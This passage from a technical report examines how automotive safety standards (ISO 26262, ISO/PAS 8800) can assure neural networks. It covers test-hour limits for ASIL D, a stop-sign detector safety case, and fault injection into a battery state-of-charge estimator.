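A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the ASIL D figure becomes 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Braband and Schäbe also give 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4 and say that such figures are hard to reach in practice. (For SIL 1 they give 3 million hours, but their 2015 paper gives 300,000, which is what the formula yields for a target of 10⁻⁵.)

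The table shows that road tests before release cannot demonstrate an ASIL D rate. Customers' cars could collect enough hours in a year, but by then people would have been exposed to the risk. Manufacturers would also have to leave the network unchanged for that year, and most would want to release an improved version sooner.

### What counts as one failure

The last row of the table assumes that any wrong frame violates the safety goal. At 30 frames per second, a camera delivers 108,000 frames per hour, which gives the limit of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. SMIRK's detector had a reported false positive rate of 0.015% per image, even with the anomaly detector's help. At its minimum of 10 images per second, it would produce about five false positives per hour if it ran continuously.

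SMIRK would not brake five times an hour, though, because its network runs only after the radar detects an object on a collision course, and some false positives are badly placed boxes around real pedestrians. Safety depends on how often the whole chain, from sensor to brakes, does something dangerous.

Errors also matter more if they persist. Most systems track objects over time, so one missed frame does little harm, but half a second without a detection could delay braking. Suppose a network processes 30 frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, and the system fails if the network misses 15 frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing 15 given frames would be 10⁻³⁰, and the system would practically never fail. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so misses tend to come in runs. If the error rate is still 1% but the runs average 20 frames,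 about half of them last at least 15 frames, and the system fails about once in every two and a quarter minutes that a pedestrian is in view.

A safety argument should therefore count encounters, where one encounter covers everything from the pedestrian's first appearance until the car has passed. To get from encounters to hazards, *Safe AI* (2022) uses conditional probability. If a perception fault is the only possible cause of a system failure, then:

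P(system failure) = P(perception fault) × P(system failure, given a perception fault)

Suppose a car meets 20 pedestrians per hour, and its camera network misses one in 10,000 for long enough to matter. A radar channel also fails for one in 100 of those. The car then fails to react to a pedestrian 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is 2,000 times the ASIL D target. If only one pedestrian in 1,000 is in the car's path, the rate for those pedestrians is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still twice the target.

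Two of these factors are easy to get wrong. The team has to measure the radar's failures on the pedestrians that the camera missed, since the two channels may fail on the same cases. The hazard analysis may also have already accounted for how rarely pedestrians step into the car's path, through a lower exposure rating and thus a lower ASIL. In that case, multiplying by that rarity again would count it twice.

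### A stop-sign detector with a target

Kläs and colleagues show how such an argument could look for a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of the network missing a sign without warning the rest of the car is at most 0.002. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, this allows fewer than 149 such misses. The limit is below 200, which is 0.002 of 100,000, because a network that exceeds the allowed probability could still have 200 or fewer misses by chance.

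They then add conditions that a plain test ignores. Each row below includes the ones above it.

| Added to the argument | Miss rate that the test must rule out |
|---|---|
| Nothing: perfect labels, and the car never leaves the intended conditions | 0.0020 |
| The car is outside those conditions 0.05% of the time and always fails there | 0.0015 |
| A run-time monitor catches at least 30% of the misses | 0.0021 |
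| GPS detects 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the 0.05% | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong, and each wrong label hides a miss | 0.0015 |

The 30% in the third row is a cautious estimate, based on a monitor that caught 85 of about 200 misses. Kläs and colleagues recommend general detectors for unfamiliar inputs but leave them out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Under the first row's assumptions, a 0.1% rate of label errors lowers the limit from 149 misses to 64.

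If a car passes five stop signs per hour, the target of 0.002 allows one unnoticed miss every 100 hours, which is a million times the ASIL D target rate for hardware failures. The example is deliberately simple, and Kläs and colleagues expect other measures in the car to reduce the risk further, but those measures would have to provide nearly all of the safety.

The images also have to be independent. If the 100,000 images came from 1,000 drives past a sign, with 100 frames each, the team would have closer to 1,000 independent trials. At 99.99% confidence, 1,000 trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 0.009, which does not meet the target.

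### The older debate about software

Researchers argued over measuring ordinary software this way long before neural networks became common in cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at the levels life-critical systems need, because it would take an impractical amount of testing. Models that extrapolate from falling failure counts do not avoid the problem. Neither does running several separately written versions, since nobody can justify assuming that they fail independently.

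*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) added that good engineering practice cannot supply the missing proof either. Combining different kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not ultrahigh ones. This was a criticism of both sides, since neither process rigour nor testing shows that software fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. In a 2025 talk, Strigini recalled Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight into a claimed fact. In Strigini's experience, writing out the probabilistic argument usually leaves a more modest claim that someone might actually support.

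Ordinary software has one defence that a network lacks. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats process rigour as grounds for confidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. The probability that it survives n demands is then:

P(no failure) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × P(no failure, given faulty)

If an assessor is 99% confident that a small braking routine is fault-free, the probability that it never fails is at least 99%, however long it runs. Rigour can therefore support a claim that no feasible test could. But a network that has missed even one pedestrian in testing is not fault-free, so the developer can rely only on the chance that its faults cause no failure, which shrinks as the cars drive further.

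*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) examines what a cautious assessor may conclude from such records. Without failures, confidence in a reliability claim approaches certainty as the operating record grows. Once a failure has occurred, confidence approaches a different limit. If the assessor starts with too few assumptions, any failure counts as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. An assessor therefore needs detailed prior evidence about a network to credit it with a low but non-zero error rate.

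Measurement can still be useful at failure rates above 10⁻⁸, even though it cannot reach 10⁻⁸ itself. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that teams can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require this because it is unlikely to be practical in every case, so a team that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

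### Proven in use

The proven-in-use argument in Part 8 is the one route in ISO 26262 that lets a developer justify reusing software, as well as hardware, by its service history. At ASIL D, the developer must show with 70% confidence that incidents that could violate a safety goal occur less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour. This takes 1.2 × 10⁹ hours of operation without any such incident.

Schäbe and Braband require that the environment be representative, that all failures be observable, and that all failures and operating times be recorded. The first condition rules out many transfers to a new vehicle or country. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a component from Ariane 4. They assume it had worked without error on all 116 of the older rocket's missions. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much faster, and the software crashed on the new rocket's first flight. A new camera angle or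 an unfamiliar type of street could likewise make a network fail.

Failures of a pedestrian detector are also hard to observe. If the car overlooks someone on the pavement and nothing happens, no one reports it. A log of complaints or crashes would therefore make the detector look far more reliable than it is.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe what a better record requires for a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. One trial is one decision by the monitor, not one camera or laser scan. Each record needs the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions, and analysts must then determine the right decision from what happened next. If the monitor intervened, the car never made the planned manoeuvre, so they must reconstruct what would have happened.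 Salako and Muhammad add that successive decisions influence each other, so treating them as independent is an approximation.

Salako and Muhammad give an example log of 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A less detailed log that recorded only the total of four failures would show a failure rate of 0.008%. But if the car needed an intervention in only 200 cases, the monitor missed 1% of them, and at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Salako and Muhammad show more generally that coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

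Newer methods reduce the effect of retraining. According to Salako and Muhammad, some let an assessor carry over part of an earlier version's record if there is reason to believe that the change was an improvement. Another, by Bishop and colleagues, starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. Both depend on an argument that the new network is no worse than the old one. An average score cannot establish that, since retraining may improve the average while creating a new group of misses.

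### What each position requires of a developer

| | As software | As a hardware part | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Rigorous methods for data, training and testing | A failure rate below the target | Both, with the rate per encounter |
| A failed test | Find the cause and remove it | Count it | Find the cause, remove groups of failures, count the rest |
| After retraining | Repeat the affected reviews and tests | Start the count again | Repeat the tests and compare each group with the old version |
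| Main weakness | Expected errors remain, and nobody says how many are acceptable | Tests cannot reach 10⁻⁸ per hour | The split between the network and the rest of the car needs its own argument |

Kläs and colleagues propose a mixed treatment in their safety case. They use one branch to argue that the developers have reduced faults as far as is reasonably practicable, and the other to argue that the network meets a numerical target. Neither branch can replace the other, because a team with a generous target might meet it easily and stop improving, and a team that has done everything practicable may still have a network that fails too often.

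The mixed treatment seems the most defensible of the three, if the developer sets a target that tests can confirm. With 95% confidence, 30,000 independent encounters without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. Other parts of the car have to provide the rest of the safety, as the radar did in the example, and ordinary software methods apply to most of those parts.

It also changes what a failed test requires. Reviewers would examine every miss, as Salay and Czarnecki demand, but they would look for what the misses have in common. A group of missed construction workers, for example, points to a gap in the training data and should block the release until the team closes it. A few misses with no common feature are acceptable if their number is within the target. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which misses belong together, so the team should define the groups and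 their limits before it sees the results. Otherwise it can dismiss almost any failure as isolated.

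## A battery-charge estimator under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, defines where the assurance methods for a neural network end and those for the rest of the car begin. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) at RISE, a Swedish research institute, applied this division to a small network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. They wanted to find out how an independent assessor could use ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together.

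### From a wrong percentage to a safety requirement

The state of charge is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of its capacity. No sensor measures it directly, so conventional software estimates it by adding up the current that flows in and out, reading the voltage when the battery is at rest, and modeling the cell's chemistry. For example, if a 3 ampere-hour cell delivers 1.5 amperes for an hour, its state of charge falls by 50 percentage points.

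In the study, a recurrent network replaces this calculation. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries values forward from earlier steps. This one takes voltage, current and temperature over 300 steps and returns one percentage. Other researchers had trained it on six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell, and it performs well at 25 °C.

An estimate that is too low is dangerous during charging, because the charger keeps charging after the battery is full. Overcharging produces heat and breaks down the electrolyte. In extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which reactions inside the cell keep heating the cell. Skoglund and colleagues name gas venting into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard.

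They assign no ASIL and write no safety requirement, so the rating and requirement here are illustrative. A team might rate the event S3, because fire or toxic gas can kill, and C3, because the people in the car cannot stop it. If the team judges that people are often in or near a charging car and chooses E4, the event is ASIL D. With E3 it is ASIL C. The safety requirement could be that the estimate is never more than 5 percentage points below the true charge while the car is charging. If the charger stops at an estimated 95%, the true charge then cannot exceed 100%.

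### Which document governs which part

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors two older standards to AI. It builds on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and on ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, for functional insufficiencies, where a system does harm although nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448 applies where a car has to understand its surroundings through sensors. An engine control unit that uses AI is outside its scope but within that of ISO/PAS 8800. The battery estimator is a similar case, and Skoglund and colleagues use only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for it.

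ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the AI models in it, and ISO 26262 covers everything else, including the AI system's other components. An AI system is an element of the car that contains one or more AI components. An AI component can be an AI model or a step that prepares the input or processes the output. An AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, draws inferences from its input.

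| Part of the battery function | Governing document |
|---|---|
| The function in the vehicle, with its hazard analysis | ISO 26262 |
| A monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate | ISO 26262 |
| The code that scales the inputs to between 0 and 1 | ISO 26262 |
| The estimator as an AI system, with the requirements allocated to it | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

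The inference code is harder to classify, because it executes the model but is an ordinary program. Assessing it under ISO 26262 seems the better reading, since a developer who assessed it with the weights under ISO/PAS 8800 might skip checks that would have found faults.

Skoglund and colleagues recommend using the monitor as the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Like the safety envelope described earlier, the monitor is a simple program without learned parts. It can remove safety requirements from the network only if it can intervene in every type of network failure. Otherwise, some of the requirements still apply to the network.

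To find out which ones, the researchers treated the estimator as a sensor. Part 5 of ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures in its Table D.9: signals out of range, constant offsets, signals stuck at a valid value, and oscillation. They assigned each countermeasure in that table to the monitor or to the network, and took test methods for the monitor's share from Part 4, such as fault injection and error guessing. They used none of the Part 6 tables. Three concerns remained with the network:

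- The system must notice deviations in normal operation, such as an estimate that is stuck or oscillates.
- Test patterns with known answers must show whether the network has an offset or gets stuck.
- The system must recognise inputs outside the valid range and respond to them.

An ordinary program can help with the first of these. At 1.5 amperes, the 3 ampere-hour cell loses about 0.8 points per minute, so an estimate that drops by 5 points in a minute is wrong. The same check would catch a stuck estimate after a few minutes. The second is harder to detect because an offset that grows slowly as the battery ages passes a rate-of-change check. Skoglund and colleagues therefore also want monitoring in service to confirm that the assumptions behind the training data still hold.

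### Stuck bits in the inputs

For evidence on the second concern, they injected faults into the inputs and measured how far the estimate moved. Each input was a 64-bit floating-point number. In each run they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They covered bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs in 372 runs, leaving out the first two bits because the resulting numbers could have crashed the program.

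The effect of a stuck bit depends on its position, as with flipped bits in weights, but also on the value it belongs to. The table, calculated from the number format, shows this for two scaled readings.

| Fault | Reading 0.9 becomes | Reading 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 3 held at 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Bit 11 held at 0 | 0.225 | 0.4 (no change) |
| Bit 13 held at 0 | 0.65 | 0.275 |
| Any of bits 3 to 10 held at 1 | 0.9 (no change) | 0.4 (no change) |
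| Bit 11 held at 1 | 0.9 (no change) | 1.6 |
| Bit 12 held at 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 (no change) |

Holding bits 3 to 10 at 1 had no effect, but holding bit 3 at 0 caused large errors. Later bits mattered less and less. Faults in the voltage disturbed the estimate most, followed by current and then temperature. With bits held at 1, voltage errors were largest below about 44% charge, and current errors were largest above about 73%. Skoglund and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number format, because the bit patterns of voltage and current change as their values fall during the discharge. Holding bits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimate least, which suggests that the network gives temperature little weight.

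The experiment shows that the estimator is sensitive to corrupted inputs, but it is weaker evidence about the hazard. The researchers measured the root mean square error and the absolute deviation, which both ignore the sign of the error. An estimate 8 points too high therefore scores the same as one 8 points too low, although only the low one leads to overcharging. The data also came from discharging, while the hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues think the results carry over, because an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge is still too low when charging starts.

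A simple range check would catch many of the faults with bits held at 1. For scaled readings between 0.25 and 1, holding any of bits 3 to 12 at 1 either changes nothing or gives a value of 1 or more, which a correct reading reaches only at the top of its range. The check would miss bits held at 0, because they can only lower a reading and the result stays within the valid range. These faults also matter most, because a voltage that reads too low probably makes the network estimate too little charge, which is the dangerous direction.

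The monitor would have to catch those, but Skoglund and colleagues did not include it in the experiment and leave its evaluation to future work. It may miss them because it also relies on voltage. If it reads the same voltage signal as the network and that signal is stuck low, the monitor will not detect overcharging while the network's output calls for more charge. A separate voltage sensor for the monitor would remove this common cause of failure.

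Stuck bits in a scaled 64-bit number are also an unusual way to model a broken sensor, because they resemble a memory fault after the reading has entered the computer. A sensor stuck at a valid value, the failure that Part 5 lists, would repeat the same voltage for the whole cycle, which would be just as easy to test.

### An argument in place of the method tables

ISO/PAS 8800 contains no equivalent of the Part 6 tables. ISO explains in the introduction that it considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and the state of the art changes so quickly. Developers instead build an assurance argument for their own project, a set of claims about safety with the evidence for each. The clauses guide them through the work that produces the evidence. The table matches the clauses with the ISO 26262 activities they correspond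 to most closely.

| ISO 26262 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Rationale for the chosen methods | Clause 8, the assurance argument |
| Software safety requirements | Clause 9, AI safety requirements, with metrics and thresholds |
| Tables 1 to 3, 5 and 6 on notations and design | Clause 10, choice of AI technology and of architectural and development measures |
| No equivalent in Part 6 | Clause 11, requirements, design, verification and maintenance of data sets |
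| Tables 4 and 7 to 15 on verification and testing | Clause 12, verification and validation |
| Safety analyses of the architecture | Clause 13, safety analysis of the AI system |
| No equivalent in Part 6 | Clause 14, field data, re-evaluation and retraining after release |
| Part 8 rules for software tools | Clause 15, confidence in AI frameworks and tools |

The work starts from requirements that the vehicle's engineers have allocated to the AI system, since hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers refine these allocated requirements using the functional requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, desired safety properties, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. For the battery estimator, the input definition would list the temperatures,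 currents and battery ages for which the 5-point limit has to hold.

When a test fails, the team evaluates the risk and looks for the cause in the requirements, the data or the model design. Suppose the estimate is 8 percentage points too low at −10 °C because the training data contained no cold cells. The team could add cold cycles and retrain, detect low temperatures and switch to current counting, or lower the charging limit in the cold. The last two options change the system around the network, so the requirements for the network and for that system have to change together. Skoglund and colleagues describe this feedback as part of the life cycle.

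They also write that the opacity of most AI models rules out inspection and formal methods for showing that a model meets its requirements. The proofs about the highway predictor show that this claim is too sweeping. The battery estimator takes 900 numbers at a time, and a proof over all of them would be difficult. But a team could try to prove a limited property, such as a bound on how much a small change in voltage can change the estimate.

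### Where numerical targets come from

ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments (8.6) and on metrics and thresholds (9.5.5), but the target value has to come from the vehicle level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this arrangement. ISO assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under limited conditions and call on the driver when they cannot continue.

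The breakdown is easier for the battery because only a few parts lie between the estimate and the hazard. Suppose the carmaker accepts one overcharge in 100 million charges, and the monitor fails to intervene in one case in 100,000. The estimate may then be dangerously low in one charge in 1,000, provided the estimator and the monitor fail independently. About 3,000 independent test charges without a dangerous error would support that figure with 95% confidence. Six charges without one would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 39%.

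Every number in this example except the confidence limits is an assumption, and neither document provides it. A team could borrow the hardware failure targets of Part 5, but it would have to justify that choice in its own argument. The target for the network also depends heavily on the monitor. If the network and the monitor read the same faulty voltage sensor, the factor of 100,000 and the figure of one in 1,000 are both wrong.

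### CARIAD's objection

*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), an article by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, objects that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should comply with an ASIL. ISO 26262 describes what each ASIL requires, but it has no phases or test methods for machine learning. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) made the same complaint about the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, but Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, so the two complaints are not independent.

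The complaint is factually accurate. In the battery example, moving from ASIL B to ASIL D would change the marks in most of the Part 6 tables. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team has to work out for itself what the higher level requires, such as more test charges, a tighter limit or a second estimator. Two suppliers could deliver very different amounts of evidence for the same ASIL, and a carmaker comparing their offers would have trouble judging which had done enough.

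It is less clear that a table would have helped. If ISO had written one in 2018, it might have highly recommended neuron coverage at ASIL D, and suppliers would have spent years measuring it, though later experiments found it a poor guide to faults. The recommendations in Part 6 reflect decades of experience with ordinary code. Nobody has comparable evidence that one method is better than another at finding dangerous faults in neural networks. CARIAD's complaint is strongest for requirements that least need that kind of evidence, such as the amount of test data or the independence of the testers. ISO could grade both by ASIL without choosing between competing techniques.

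### Two proposals for the missing methods

Iyenghar and colleagues propose adding three phases to ISO 26262 for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has defined inputs, desired properties of its outputs, and test methods. The properties include completeness, consistency, robustness, explainability and the handling of uncertainty. Iyenghar writes in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025) that the team chose the properties by expert judgement and took the test methods from the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems.

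Iyenghar and colleagues connect methods with ASILs by borrowing the levels of rigour from IEC 61508. In that standard, R1 means a method has no objective acceptance criteria or only limited ones. R2 means it has objective criteria that give high confidence in the desired property, and R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds. They use R1 and R2 and cover only ASIL A and B.

On this scale, the stuck-bit experiment would be at most R1, because it set no limit on the estimate's error. Adding a limit, such as at most 5 points too low for any single stuck bit, would move it towards R2. The distinction is useful, and a team can act on it immediately. But the battery hazard would probably be ASIL C or D, and Iyenghar leaves levels that high to future work.

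The evidence that the scheme works is thin. CARIAD reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use it, and quotes one engineer who says it helped find gaps in the data for a driver-assistance model. The benefit is plausible, but CARIAD gives no figures and is describing its own product.

DL-SPICE, the guideline that the American carmakers published through their research body USCAR, starts from the relationship between a carmaker and its supplier. Li and colleagues modelled it on Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how well a company develops software. It is a template with eleven sections, from the component's name and requirements through data, training and verification to monitoring after release. Some sections call for precise figures. For example, one sample camera specification requires detection up to 100 metres, at least 0.1 lux of light and less than 20 pixels of motion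 blur. The guideline also calls for cases likely to fool the component, such as banners with pictures of people.

Filling in this template for the battery estimator would reveal the mismatch between discharge data and a charging hazard early, because the supplier has to state the operating conditions and show that the data match them. The template advises suppliers to discuss any relevant safety requirements with the carmaker, but does not specify how much evidence an ASIL requires.

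Its section on target code comes closest to an existing row of Part 6, the back-to-back comparison test in Table 7. The last column below illustrates how the scheme of Iyenghar and colleagues could apply to the same test. It does not reproduce a row from their paper.

| | Part 6, Table 7 | USCAR guideline, section 9 | Same test in the Iyenghar scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | Drawn model and generated code | Trained network and the code for the car's processor | Trained network and deployed network |
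| Reason for differences | Faults in code generation | Merged layers, fewer bits per number, new library functions | The same |
| Inputs | Test cases from the unit's requirements | Real sensor data, edge cases, changed sensor positions | Chosen for the desired property |
| Grading | + at ASIL A and B, ++ at C and D | None | R1 without a tolerance, R2 with a justified one, for ASIL A and B |
| Pass criterion | Agreement within a tolerance the developer sets | No significant difference | Set by the developer |

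The USCAR text describes most specifically what can go wrong, and only the Part 6 row grades the test up to ASIL D. None of the three gives a numerical tolerance. A developer could already enter the USCAR version under the existing row, since ISO 26262 allows substitutes with a rationale. Li and colleagues kept their guideline light because the field was immature and they expected international standards to follow. They finished this version in March 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared.

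### The third edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO began revising Part 6 and Part 5, which covers hardware, on 21 October 2024. In June 2026 the new Part 6 was still a working draft, an early version circulated among the committee's experts.

The project listings of ISO and of DIN, the German standards institute, do not give the aims of the revision. UL gave the most detailed account of them in a January 2024 forecast. Besides the changes to Annex C described earlier, UL expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to align ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. The forecast came nine months before the revision formally began, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry expected than of what the draft contains.

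Forecasts of the release date have moved back:

| Forecast made | By | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | UL | 2027 |
| July 2026 | Omnex | Second quarter of 2028 |

In its *Automotive Standards Update*, the training and consulting company Omnex expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026, the draft for public comment a year later and the final draft in the first quarter of 2028. This leaves very little time between the last two steps, because national bodies normally have twelve weeks to vote on the public draft and the committee then has to deal with their comments. Part 6 had drawn about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps the committee still has to address, so Part 6 was probably not settled on this point in the summer of 2026.

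ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that is valid for three years. ISO may extend it once, for up to three more years, after which it must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. The first period ends in December 2027, probably before the third edition of ISO 26262 is published. Separate ISO working groups are responsible for functional safety and for safety and AI, so they will have to agree on the boundary between the two areas.

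According to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, the AI group also began work on a report of that title, ISO/TR 25026, on 2 June 2026. A technical report contains no requirements, so it cannot prescribe methods for each ASIL. It could still help with CARIAD's complaint if it collects evidence on which metrics predict failures on the road, because any later table with marks for ASIL A to D would need that evidence.
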